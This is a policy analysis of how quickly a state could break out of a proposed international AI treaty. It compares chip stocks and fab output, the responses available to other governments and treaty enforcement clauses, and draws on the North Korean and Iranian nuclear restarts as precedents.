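A domestic court that could order the government to return the fab would be a greater obstacle, especially in the United States. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so, and the companies got their mills back.

A modern president might avoid that problem by asking Congress for a new law or by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' without taking over the factory. Even Truman kept the mills for eight weeks, several times as long as the Arizona fab would need to print the processors for a first cluster.

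## How much would new chips add before other states could respond?

A state that leaves the treaty may not need its fabs at first, because it already owns AI chips. These are in declared data centres with power, cooling and network links, so the state could start training on them within days of the inspectors leaving. A cluster of new chips would take at least four months, and more than a year if the fab had been making phone chips. This is the strongest objection to worrying about declared fabs, and it is correct for the first year or two after a withdrawal, unless the treaty has already put most of the existing chips out of the state's reach.

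### How many chips does China already have?

Koopmanschap and Barten cite 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 1.12 million belong to China. These figures are probably H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Both shares fit a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

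Huawei's output is much smaller relative to Nvidia's when measured in computing power instead of number of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, so Huawei would make about a quarter as many. Epoch AI also converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. By that measure, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even that probably overstates Huawei's relative output, because the conversion ignores software, and Huawei's is less mature.

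The Chinese figure of 1.12 million leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Adding the central estimate brings China's total to about 1.8 million. Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate where AI computing capacity ended up, and its *AI chips* puts China's share at about 10 percent of the total since 2022. If that share applied to the 20.2 million, China would have about 2 million, close to the 1.8 million reached by adding smuggled chips.

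Huawei's expected output for 2026 would raise China's stock to nearly 2.7 million by the end of the year, before counting other makers' chips or subtracting any that had failed.

Even the 1.8 million is 18 times as large as the example cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency assumed in the MIRI draft, 100,000 H100s would need about four months after the cluster was finished to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft's ceiling. A tenth of China's existing stock would need a little over two months and could start almost at once, so the run would finish before a converted phone-chip line had produced its first processor.

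The state would lose some time gathering its chips. They belong to many companies, and Nvidia and Huawei chips do not work well together in one training run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. A state that wanted a very large cluster might have to move servers between sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that new chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to a working cluster. Moved chips would probably take about as long, which is still faster than making new ones.

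### How long would the fabs take to match the stock?

How much computing power new chips would add depends mostly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to about 73,000 H100s a month, but much of that output relies on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only about 240,000 of the chips. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so output using only Chinese-made HBM would be equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s a month.

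| China's stock, in H100-equivalents | Months to double it at 73,000 a month | Months to double it at 10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12 million (end of 2025, without smuggled chips) | 15 | 112 |
| 1.78 million (end of 2025, with smuggled chips) | 24 | 178 |
| 2.66 million (end of 2026, with Huawei's 2026 output) | 36 | 266 |

These estimates assume constant output and no wait for the first new chips. The true figure for a breakout in 2027 would probably lie between the two columns. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity, and including them would raise domestic output to about 41,000 H100-equivalents a month. But Huawei designed those chips for running finished models, and they would be less useful for training. Epoch AI expects China's growing HBM production to support about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, slightly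 more than Huawei's total for 2026.

Doubling the stock also overstates how much the new chips would have done by then, because they arrive gradually. If S is the existing stock and r is monthly output, the old chips have supplied S × t chip-months of computing after t months, and the new ones r × t² / 2. The two are equal when

t = 2S / r

which is twice the doubling time. With a stock of 1.78 million and the higher output, the new chips would need about four years to do as much work as the old ones.

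The same is true of the United States, although its fabs are much better. Epoch AI estimates that the country has received about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, which would be about 14.5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. On the earlier assumptions, TSMC's Arizona fab could print processors for about 300,000 H100-equivalents a month. At that rate, matching the American stock would take four years, even if memory and packaging kept up.

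### When would the fabs matter more?

If chips stay in service for L years and a country makes R of them each year, its stock eventually settles at R × L. If we assume chips last five years, China's lower output of 120,000 H100-equivalents a year would support only 600,000, so its stock of 1.78 million would shrink by two thirds. The higher output would support 4.4 million. After five years, China's stock would depend on its fabs and on what it could import.

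This usual reply to the objection applies to a long contest, not to the months after a withdrawal. If a treaty let fabs run at a steady rate, the stock of chips would always equal about L years of their output, so a state that broke out would need another L years of production to double it.

Chips also become outdated. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, so one chip made in late 2028 should do the work of about four made in 2026. But the strict treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban research into faster or more efficient AI chips, partly because efficient chips are easier to hide. If states obeyed the ban, a chip made ten years into the treaty might be no better than one made at the start.

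The fabs would matter much sooner if the treaty had removed or disabled the existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals they compared include kill switches on chips, and three include licences that a chip must renew to keep working. Either method could leave a withdrawing state with chips it could not use, unless it found a way around the controls. A treaty that capped the number of chips, or allowed only chips that cannot train large models, would have a similar effect. If 95 percent of China's 1.78 million H100-equivalents were unavailable, the fabs could match the remaining 89,000 in little more than a month at the higher production rate, or in nine months at the lower one.

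Simply switching chips off would achieve less, because the state can turn the power back on once the inspectors have gone. Koopmanschap and Barten do consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort, since gathering the chips in monitored buildings lets the operator cut their power from a single point.

A treaty that removed every chip known from official sales might still leave the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in place. The fabs would need nine months to make that many at the higher rate, and more than five years at the lower one. A treaty body therefore can't assume that fabs are the main route to a breakout until it has found most of the chips.

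Fabs may also contribute more before a withdrawal than after it, because the state can later misuse the stock of chips that its declared fabs made legally. Gan's model of an American-Chinese pause shows the effect on warning time. In his example, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If both sides' computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, catching up takes less than six months once the pause has lasted two years. The numbers are illustrative and Gan considers secret advances, but the extra chips would speed up an open breakout in the same way.

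### What could other states do?

The quickest response for other states is to resume their own AI development. They also have chips in data centres and could begin training on them as soon as the first state gave notice. Gan argues that the threat to resume is credible whenever a country cares more about its strategic position than about the cost and risk of starting again. However, resuming development does nothing to stop the state that left.

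Cutting off supplies would slow new production, although stocks of memory and spare parts could delay the effect for months. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. That figure measures the effect on the whole economy, so it is a rough guide to how much a cut-off might hurt China but not to how soon Huawei would run out of memory. A cut-off would hardly affect chips that are already installed, because China can provide the electricity and occasional repairs they need.

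Broader sanctions, such as freezing assets or blocking trade, work by making the state regret its decision. They could take years to work, and a government that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage may accept the harm. Finke assumes that great powers in such a treaty would face few material constraints, and that a violation would mainly damage their reputations. He adds that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain.

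Sabotage and military force could work within days. Attacks on data centres would stop training at once, but the state could prepare by spreading its chips out. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. About 180 smaller sites could hold China's 1.78 million H100-equivalents. No single strike would then destroy the stock, although training across so many sites would be slower, and people or power records might still reveal them.

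A fab cannot be dispersed the way chips can. Attacking a fab would do little to stop the first training run, but it could prevent the state from replacing its chips for years. A government that wanted to end the breakout completely would therefore have to attack both the fabs and the existing chips.

### The protective actions article

Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets any member take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that a state or another actor is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to try. The target may be a member or a non-member, so a state could not escape the article by withdrawing. The permitted actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

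Under the draft, members must try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before acting, except in an emergency. An action must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state may not use it to annex territory or change a government. The state must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop. Other members agree not to treat the action as aggression or retaliate against it. The treaty's Executive Council reviews the action and can call for sanctions if it was unjustified.

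Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other treaties usually leave such threats unspoken. They argue that stating the threats strengthens deterrence, because states know what to expect, and allows the treaty to limit misuse. The precedents they cite are the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the 2025 strikes on Iran, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges.

None of those targets had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China, the states with the most AI chips, both do. The promise not to retaliate binds only members of the treaty, so a country that had just left would be free to answer a strike on its fabs with its own strikes. The article is therefore a much more credible threat against a smaller country than against the United States or China, the two countries most able to break out. The Security Council would also be of little use against them, since both can veto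 its resolutions.

Escalation could begin before anyone fires a missile. A state that expects an attack has good reasons to withdraw without warning, scatter its chips and put its forces on alert. Its neighbours might read those steps as proof that it is racing towards superintelligence, even if it is only preparing to defend itself.

After the inspectors leave, outsiders can see that a fab is running but not what its chips are for, and the state could say it was only serving ordinary customers. Other governments might act too late if they waited for clear evidence of a forbidden training run, but acting sooner would risk bombing a civilian factory on a guess. The draft partly avoids this problem by allowing only members to own AI chips or fabs that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. But under general international law a treaty does not bind a state outside it, and lawyers disagree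 about when the UN Charter's right of self-defence allows a state to strike first.

A state could also misuse the article to destroy a competitor's chip industry. The council's review would discourage this only if the council were independent, but the draft gives it just two initial members, the United States and China. If China withdrew before the council admitted anyone else, the United States would be reviewing its own attack. The draft requires an action to end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, or once the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips. But without China, the United States would probably have the most say over whether either had happened. A larger council that had to approve attacks in advance would be a better safeguard, but it would take longer to act.

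These objections don't show that a treaty should rule out force. As Scher and colleagues point out, governments could still use force if the treaty didn't mention it. A written article would at least set rules for its use, even if governments might break them. But it would be a mistake to count on force when deciding how much warning time is enough.

### Would anyone act in time?

Warning time helps only if governments use it. A measure comes in time when

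a + e < T

where a is the time that governments need to agree on it, e is the time it takes to have an effect, and T is the breakout time. Suppose they need five months to agree on a supply cut-off and the shortages take nine more to reduce chip output. The cut-off would come too late to stop a phone-chip line that finished its cluster in 13 months. If they had agreed on it beforehand, it would take effect four months before the cluster was ready.

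Under the draft treaty, a member accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Those deadlines speed up the exchange of information, but a state that has openly left has nothing to clarify, and the hard decision about how to respond has no deadline. Allies were slow to match American export controls, which suggests that this decision could take months.

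Governments would have reasons to delay even if they agreed about the danger. Sanctions cost money immediately, while the harm they prevent is uncertain and some way off. Each government would prefer another to bear the cost. In the early months of a fab conversion, the factory might look much as it had before, which would make it easy to wait for more evidence.

Scher and colleagues say they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty would be enough to stop a rogue state, even if AI hardware still existed. They accept that the will to adopt such a treaty does not exist today. Governments that signed one would presumably be more worried about AI than they are now, so they might be more willing to enforce it. But that worry could fade during a long and successful pause.

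If a state broke out using existing chips, other governments would have so little time to respond that only measures agreed in advance could work. The main benefit of putting those chips out of reach is that the state would then depend on new ones, which would give other governments months to organise a response.

### From one breakout to a race

If China left the treaty, the United States would probably consider leaving too. It has seven or eight times as much AI computing capacity as China, so it could expect to win a race that began the day China withdrew. This should discourage China from leaving first. The threat of a Chinese response would do much less to discourage the United States from leaving, because China could not catch up by restarting its own work on far fewer chips.

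The law might make it easier for other states to withdraw too. Finke notes that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. He thinks this would likely apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than its members. A state that had just broken out could fit that description, and each further withdrawal would strengthen the case for the next.

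Gan finds that mutual racing remains an equilibrium in his model even when cooperation would leave both countries better off. Once each country expects the other to race, neither can gain by stopping alone, so a breakout could end the treaty even if the first state never finished its cluster.

Restarting could also help the state that left. In Gan's example, a country six months behind initially gets about four fifths of its progress from methods that spread from the leader. If the United States resumed work and its discoveries leaked or appeared in published research, China would advance faster than it could alone. The United States could limit this with secrecy, but that would make it harder for either side to tell how far ahead the other was.

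A race would also bring back the danger that the treaty was meant to prevent. In his main scenario, Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if AI development runs at full speed, and he also considers a 25 percent chance. Both figures are assumptions, but a government that believed even the lower one might hesitate to restart, and a state planning to withdraw could count on that hesitation.

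## What happened when nuclear facilities were restarted?

No state has broken out from declared chip factories, so estimates of how long it would take are not based on a real case. The nearest cases are North Korea and Iran, which each restarted nuclear facilities that an agreement had frozen or limited. International inspectors recorded many of the dates. Equipment that had stayed in place was running again within days or weeks, but some facilities that had lost a vital part or decayed never restarted. Both countries could build and repair most of what they needed, which no state can yet do for an advanced fab.

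### North Korea from 1994 to 2003

A state can make bomb material by enriching uranium or by producing plutonium. To produce plutonium, it runs uranium fuel through a reactor and dissolves the spent fuel to extract the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. North Korea's site at Yongbyon had a small reactor, a plant that made the reactor's fuel rods and a reprocessing plant.

In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze all three and to stop building two larger reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, kept inspectors at Yongbyon throughout the freeze. The reactor's 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed there, in steel canisters at the bottom of a cooling pond.

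The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and, with its partners, stopped fuel oil shipments. The IAEA's *Aplicación de salvaguardias en la República Popular Democrática de Corea* (2011), an official history of the inspections, records that North Korea lifted the freeze on 12 December and began cutting seals on 21 December. By 26 December it was moving fresh fuel into the reactor, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, and the inspectors left on 31 December.

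On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea counted the notice it had given in 1993, which it had suspended one day before the three months ended.

On 6 February North Korea announced that the reactor was running, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*. The reactor had been idle for more than eight years and restarted eight weeks after the freeze ended. Refuelling began two weeks before North Korea announced its withdrawal, so measuring the breakout from the legal notice would have left out part of it.

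Three weeks after the announcement, the IAEA said that satellite images showed signs of activity but that it could not verify a restart because it no longer had inspectors on the ground, according to UN News' *IAEA deplores alleged restart of nuclear facility in DPR of Korea* (2003).

The best account of the reprocessing comes from Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, who visited Yongbyon in January 2004 and reported to the U.S. Senate. North Korean officials told him that the reprocessing plant had run from mid-January to the end of June 2003 and could process 375 kg of uranium a day. At that rate, processing the 50 tonnes of spent fuel would take about 133 days, which fits the dates they gave. Hecker saw that the fuel rods were no longer in the pond, but he couldn't confirm that the plant had operated.

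If its officials were telling the truth, North Korea had new plutonium for perhaps four to six weapons within six months of the inspectors' departure. The Congressional Research Service puts the amount at 25 to 30 kg. All of it came from old fuel that the freeze had left in the country, not from the restarted reactor, which produces about 6 kg a year and would have needed four or five years to make as much. A state that kept its AI chips or stored dies would have a similar head start.

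The freeze did more damage to the unfinished facilities. North Korean officials said the larger reactor at Yongbyon had been within a year of completion in 1994. Hecker found cracked concrete and corroded steel there ten years later, and by 2011 North Korea was taking the reactor apart. A half-built fab could deteriorate in the same way if a treaty stopped construction for years.

### Disabling Yongbyon and undoing it

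North Korea shut the reactor down again in July 2007 under a new agreement with the United States and four other countries. This time it also agreed to disable its facilities. *Report of Visit to the Democratic People’s Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (Hecker, 2008) lists 12 disablement steps that North Korean officials had defined, 10 of which were complete by mid-February 2008. The steps were meant to make a restart harder but not impossible, and North Korea stored all the removed equipment.

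Hecker judged that a full restart might take 6 to 12 months at that point. He expected it to take 12 to 18 months if North Korea finished unloading the reactor and gave up its unused fuel. He also estimated how long it would take to undo some of the separate steps, and those estimates can be roughly compared with later events.

| What North Korea disabled | Hecker's estimate of the time to undo it | What happened later |
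|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plant: machines that move and cut spent fuel, two of four steam lines | A matter of months | North Korea said the plant was running ten days after inspectors left in April 2009 |
| Cooling tower: wooden interior removed, then the whole tower demolished in June 2008 | Less than the year the site's engineer gave for the interior | No rebuilding seen by 2011; the reactor ran without the tower from 2013 |
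| Reactor: most of the fuel removed | Close to a year to prepare replacement fuel | Signs of operation about five months after the restart announcement in 2013 |
| Fuel plant: tanks, furnaces and lathes moved to storage | About a year to make new fuel from scratch | A new enrichment plant on the same site by November 2010 |

The repairs probably took longer than those ten days. In September 2008, during a dispute over verification, North Korea said it had stopped disabling the site and was preparing to restart it. Nuclear analysts cited by PBS (2008) thought that full operation would take at least several months. According to slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022), North Korea suspended and reversed some of the disablement that September and October, then resumed removing fuel. Some of the reprocessing plant may therefore have been ready long before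 April.

In the final break, North Korea ended cooperation with the IAEA on 14 April 2009. The inspectors switched off their cameras the next day, and on 25 April North Korea announced that it was reprocessing. It said it finished by the end of August. The IAEA has never been able to confirm the reprocessing dates.

One of the 12 disablement steps helped North Korea. Workers had removed the spent fuel from the reactor, and the plant then reprocessed that fuel. Hecker had expected it to contain 10 to 12 kg of plutonium, which he estimated was enough for about two bombs. He had advised the other countries to let North Korea extract the plutonium under supervision and then ship it abroad, but the fuel was still at Yongbyon when the inspectors left.

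The reactor is a rare case in which a forecast can be checked. When North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, told VOA that this would take four to six months. The Congressional Research Service reported an estimate of about six months. Satellite images showed steam and flowing cooling water from late August, roughly five months after the announcement. The televised demolition of the cooling tower did not prevent a restart because the reactor could be cooled another way.

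But the reactor had been idle for six years by then, and North Korea could presumably have restarted it much earlier. The gap between a shutdown and a restart depends on when a government decides to act, so it doesn't measure how long the engineers needed. The same is true of the reactor's later shutdown, which lasted from December 2018 to around July 2021, according to NK News' *Restart of Yongbyon reactor reflects North Korea’s need for fissile material*.

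For part of the time that its plutonium plants were frozen, North Korea worked on uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. It told Hecker's group that it began building an enrichment plant in April 2009, immediately after the inspectors left. When the group saw the plant 19 months later, it appeared to hold about 2,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines used for enrichment. The IAEA traced some of the technology to a smuggling network, so North Korea had probably started on the parts well before 2009.

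### How to calculate enrichment breakout

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Nuclear breakout time usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It doesn't include the time needed to build the weapon, which could add months or longer.

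Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). If a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium and produces P kilograms of enriched product and W kilograms of waste, the work is

SW = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. V is a standard function that gives a value to each level of enrichment:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

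The breakout time is then the work needed divided by the work that the centrifuges can do in a year.

The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing this from natural uranium takes about 5,360 separative work units (SWU) if the waste is 0.3 percent uranium-235.

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of its basic IR-1 centrifuges. Each does roughly 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, or about 4,550 SWU in total. They would need 14 months to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium alone.

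Iran could also keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, enriched to 3.67 percent. That contains about 203 kg of uranium, enough for a quarter of the bomb's material with only 350 SWU of further work. The other three quarters would take about 4,060 SWU from natural uranium, so

T = (350 + 4,060) / 4,550 = 0.97 years

or a little under 12 months. American officials put Iran's breakout time under the agreement at about a year.

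The calculation assumes that Iran left its other machines in storage. If it had reinstalled another 5,060 after three months, the rest of the work would have gone twice as fast and the total time would have fallen to a little over seven months.

The starting material matters even more. The table shows the enrichment work needed for one bomb and how long the 5,060 permitted centrifuges would take to do it, not counting the time to rearrange their pipes. The figures for enriched starting materials are based on waste with the same share of uranium-235 as natural uranium.

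| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67 percent | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | Almost 4 months |
| 20 percent | 129 kg | 430 SWU | 5 weeks |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 110 SWU | 9 days |

Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes nearly three quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 60 percent takes about 98 percent of that work. A country with a stockpile of enriched uranium has therefore already done most of the work, much as a country with a stockpile of finished dies has already done part of its chip production.

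### Iran from 2015 to 2025

Iran had carried out most of its side of the agreement by January 2016. It shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and moved about 13,000 centrifuges into monitored storage at Natanz, its main enrichment site. At Fordow, the plant inside a mountain, 1,044 centrifuges stayed in place but could not enrich uranium. Iran also removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, and filled it with concrete.

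The United States left the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then broke them one at a time, usually with an announcement. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and on enrichment. In September it began preparing to run more of its advanced centrifuges. On 5 November it announced that it would enrich uranium at Fordow, and IAEA inspectors confirmed that it was doing so from 9 November.

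In January 2020 Iran said it would no longer observe any limit on its centrifuges. A year later it began enriching uranium to 20 percent. It began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, within a week of sabotage that damaged centrifuges at Natanz.

American estimates of the breakout time fell from about a year to three or four months by early 2021. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, told Congress it was about 12 days. Iran had added many better centrifuges by then, but the table suggests that it hardly needed them for one bomb. With enough uranium already enriched to 60 percent, even the centrifuges allowed under the 2015 deal could have enriched it for a bomb in just over a week.

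Unlike North Korea, Iran never left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors watched much of this happen. Each step was small enough that other governments could treat it as a bargaining move. A state with chip factories could erode an AI treaty similarly, for instance by letting its permitted stock of dies or memory grow a little further past the limit each year. By the time it gave notice of withdrawal, most of the time needed for breakout might already have passed.

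### Iran after the strikes

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed the sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. Further strikes followed in a second war that began on 28 February 2026. Heavy fighting wound down in April, but talks on new nuclear limits had not begun by mid-November, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

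The IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily before the first strikes. Since then, Iran has shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that Iran was not giving inspectors access even to undamaged sites, except the Bushehr power plant, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council in September 2026 for breaking its obligations, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports.

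As far as outsiders can tell, Iran has not restarted the bombed plants. Grossi said in October 2026 that nothing indicated that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild them, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. That was 16 months after the first strikes, far longer than any of Iran's earlier restarts took. But Iran had good reason to expect that a rebuilt plant would be bombed again, so the delay can't be attributed to engineering alone.

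The uranium is a bigger worry than the plants. The IAEA cannot say where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is or what condition it is in. At 42 kg per bomb, this is enough for ten. One group of 174 advanced centrifuges, each providing roughly 5 SWU a year, could finish enriching the material for one bomb in about seven weeks. It is not publicly known whether Iran has such a group hidden or can still get to the uranium. If both are true, bombing three large plants added weeks to Iran's breakout time, whereas the 2015 limits added most of a year.

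### Stored centrifuges and a core full of concrete

The same agreement covered Iran's centrifuges and its Arak reactor, so the two can be compared. The centrifuges left in place at Fordow were enriching uranium four days after Iran's announcement. Stored centrifuges took weeks or months because technicians had to reinstall them and connect the pipes. Arak had still not started when Israel bombed it in June 2025, more than nine years after Iran removed the reactor's core.

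This is partly because centrifuges are small and nearly identical, so a plant can bring them back in groups and enrich with whatever it has, while a reactor can't run without its core vessel. A fab has both kinds of equipment, with many scanners but perhaps only one or two of some measuring instruments.

Politics also explains some of the difference. The 2015 agreement gave Iran foreign help with a redesigned reactor, and uranium offered an easier route to a bomb, so Iran had little reason to restore the old design. But in 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear agency, said that Iran had secretly bought duplicates of the tubes that it filled with concrete. If that is true, Iran had kept the option of restoring the old design, and destroying the declared parts reduced its capability less than the other countries believed.

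Neither North Korea nor Iran lost its skills. North Korea restarted a reactor after eight idle years and told Hecker that it had fixed some of the old operating problems. Inspectors who returned to the reprocessing plant in 2007 found that North Korea had improved it too, adding new equipment for turning plutonium into metal. Iran kept developing better centrifuges within the agreement's limits and was ready to install them once it stopped observing those limits. Chip engineers would keep their skills even more easily, because a declared fab would still employ them to do nearly the same work.

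### Where the comparison breaks down

The nuclear restarts were fast partly because little of the equipment came from abroad. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes the phase that produced the Yongbyon reactor as indigenous, and North Korean officials told Hecker that they had built the reprocessing plant themselves. Much of what North Korea had to replace after disablement was ordinary industrial material, such as the about 240 cubic metres of wood inside the cooling tower and the bricks that lined the fuel plant's furnaces. Chip factories, by contrast, use parts that no local workshop could replace, such as the lenses in immersion scanners.

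Neither programme was fully self-sufficient. Both countries got centrifuge technology from smugglers, and the IAEA reports that North Korea sought vacuum components, electronics and computer-controlled machine tools from a wide range of suppliers. But they needed foreign help mainly to build and expand plants, and could keep a plant running once it existed. An advanced fab needs imported parts and materials to keep running, so the nuclear record probably makes a long chip breakout look easier than it would be.

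In the first few months after withdrawal, breakout may be faster from a declared chip factory than from a frozen nuclear facility. Yongbyon took only eight weeks to restart, even though it had been frozen and some buildings had received almost no maintenance. A declared chip factory would still be running on the day of withdrawal, so if it made AI chips, it would not need restarting.

The two calculations also have different endpoints. Analysts can argue about how much material a bomb needs, but only within fairly narrow bounds. The Congressional Research Service notes that the amount depends on how sophisticated the weapon is. If a good designer needed 15 kg of uranium-235 instead of 25, Iran's breakout time under the 2015 limits would fall from nearly 12 months to six. That is a large difference, but both figures measure the time needed to produce enough material for a first bomb.

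AI has no such event. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents may be far more than a state needs or not nearly enough, depending partly on how efficient its training methods are. Better algorithms could also reduce the number of chips needed while the fab is still making them. The cluster's value also depends heavily on how large rival clusters are, whereas one bomb changes a state's position even if its enemies have thousands. A treaty body could therefore calculate a chip breakout time as carefully as the IAEA's experts calculate a nuclear one and still not know whether it was long enough.

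Stockpiled AI chips also lose their value much faster than stockpiled nuclear material, unless the treaty has stopped chips from improving. The fuel rods that North Korea reprocessed in 2003 had sat in a pond since 1994 and lost almost none of their plutonium. Enriched uranium keeps for longer than any treaty will last.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is more hopeful. He finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, and argues that with enough preparation, verifying compliance with an AI treaty need not be harder than nuclear arms control has been. But his argument is about detecting violations, and inspectors could do nothing about North Korea's withdrawal even though it was detected at once.

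How governments respond to a withdrawal depends less on the technology, and North Korea is probably the best available evidence of it. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council on 12 February 2003, six days after the reactor's restart was announced. The Council expressed concern on 9 April but did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb. That was nearly four years after the seals were cut, and more than three after North Korea said it had finished extracting the plutonium.

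## Which treaty terms would lengthen breakout?

A treaty can slow a breakout by limiting the tools, parts and chips a state has while it is still a member. Those limits still delay the state even if it ignores the treaty after withdrawing. A treaty can also require a departing state to wait out a notice period or give up its chipmaking tools. Either requirement could add much more time, but a government that has decided to break out has little reason to obey. The most detailed draft treaty has strong exit terms but makes its limit on chip production optional.

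### What the MIRI draft requires

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would monitor processors and their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the start of manufacture, through testing, packaging and assembly, until the finished chips were in a registered data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors would also monitor factories that could make AI chips but don't, which would probably include a 7 nm line making phone chips.

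The treaty's Executive Council would have to agree to each transfer of chipmaking equipment, after weighing the risk that the buyer would divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Sales of AI chips between members would instead carry a presumption of approval. The council would begin with only the United States and China, so Washington could veto ASML's equipment sales to SMIC and Beijing could veto those to Intel.

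Under these controls, members could still freely trade equipment for making advanced non-AI chips, even though the same scanner can print both kinds. Scher and colleagues leave the full list of controlled equipment to an annex. If the annex listed tools by their declared purpose, a state could import scanners for phone chips and convert the lines after it left the treaty. Listing tools by what they can print would prevent this, but it would also bring much of the ordinary chip industry under the council's control.

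The council could also cap how many AI chips members make each year. The cap is meant to let them replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, without building up capacity that would speed a breakout. The council acts only by consensus, so either founding member could block the cap.

Another article would restrict research that advances the manufacture of AI chips. If SMIC complied, its fabs would stay on roughly their present processes while China remained a member. The effect on Chinese toolmaking is less clear, since a copy of an old ASML scanner may not count as an advance.

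A state could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it would have to move its AI chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to holders the council approved, or make them permanently inoperable. In an earlier version of the withdrawal clause, *Article XV*, the treaty's agency supervised this work. The later draft also lets council members supervise it, so American officials could oversee the dismantling of a Chinese fab.

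### What other proposals would add

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Only two would control exports of fab equipment: the MIRI draft and one by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues. They are also the only two with production caps. The comparison lists neither as including fab inspections, though the MIRI draft does monitor fabs and leaves the methods to an annex. The comparison has no category for withdrawal terms because it covers only the technical means of enforcing an agreement.

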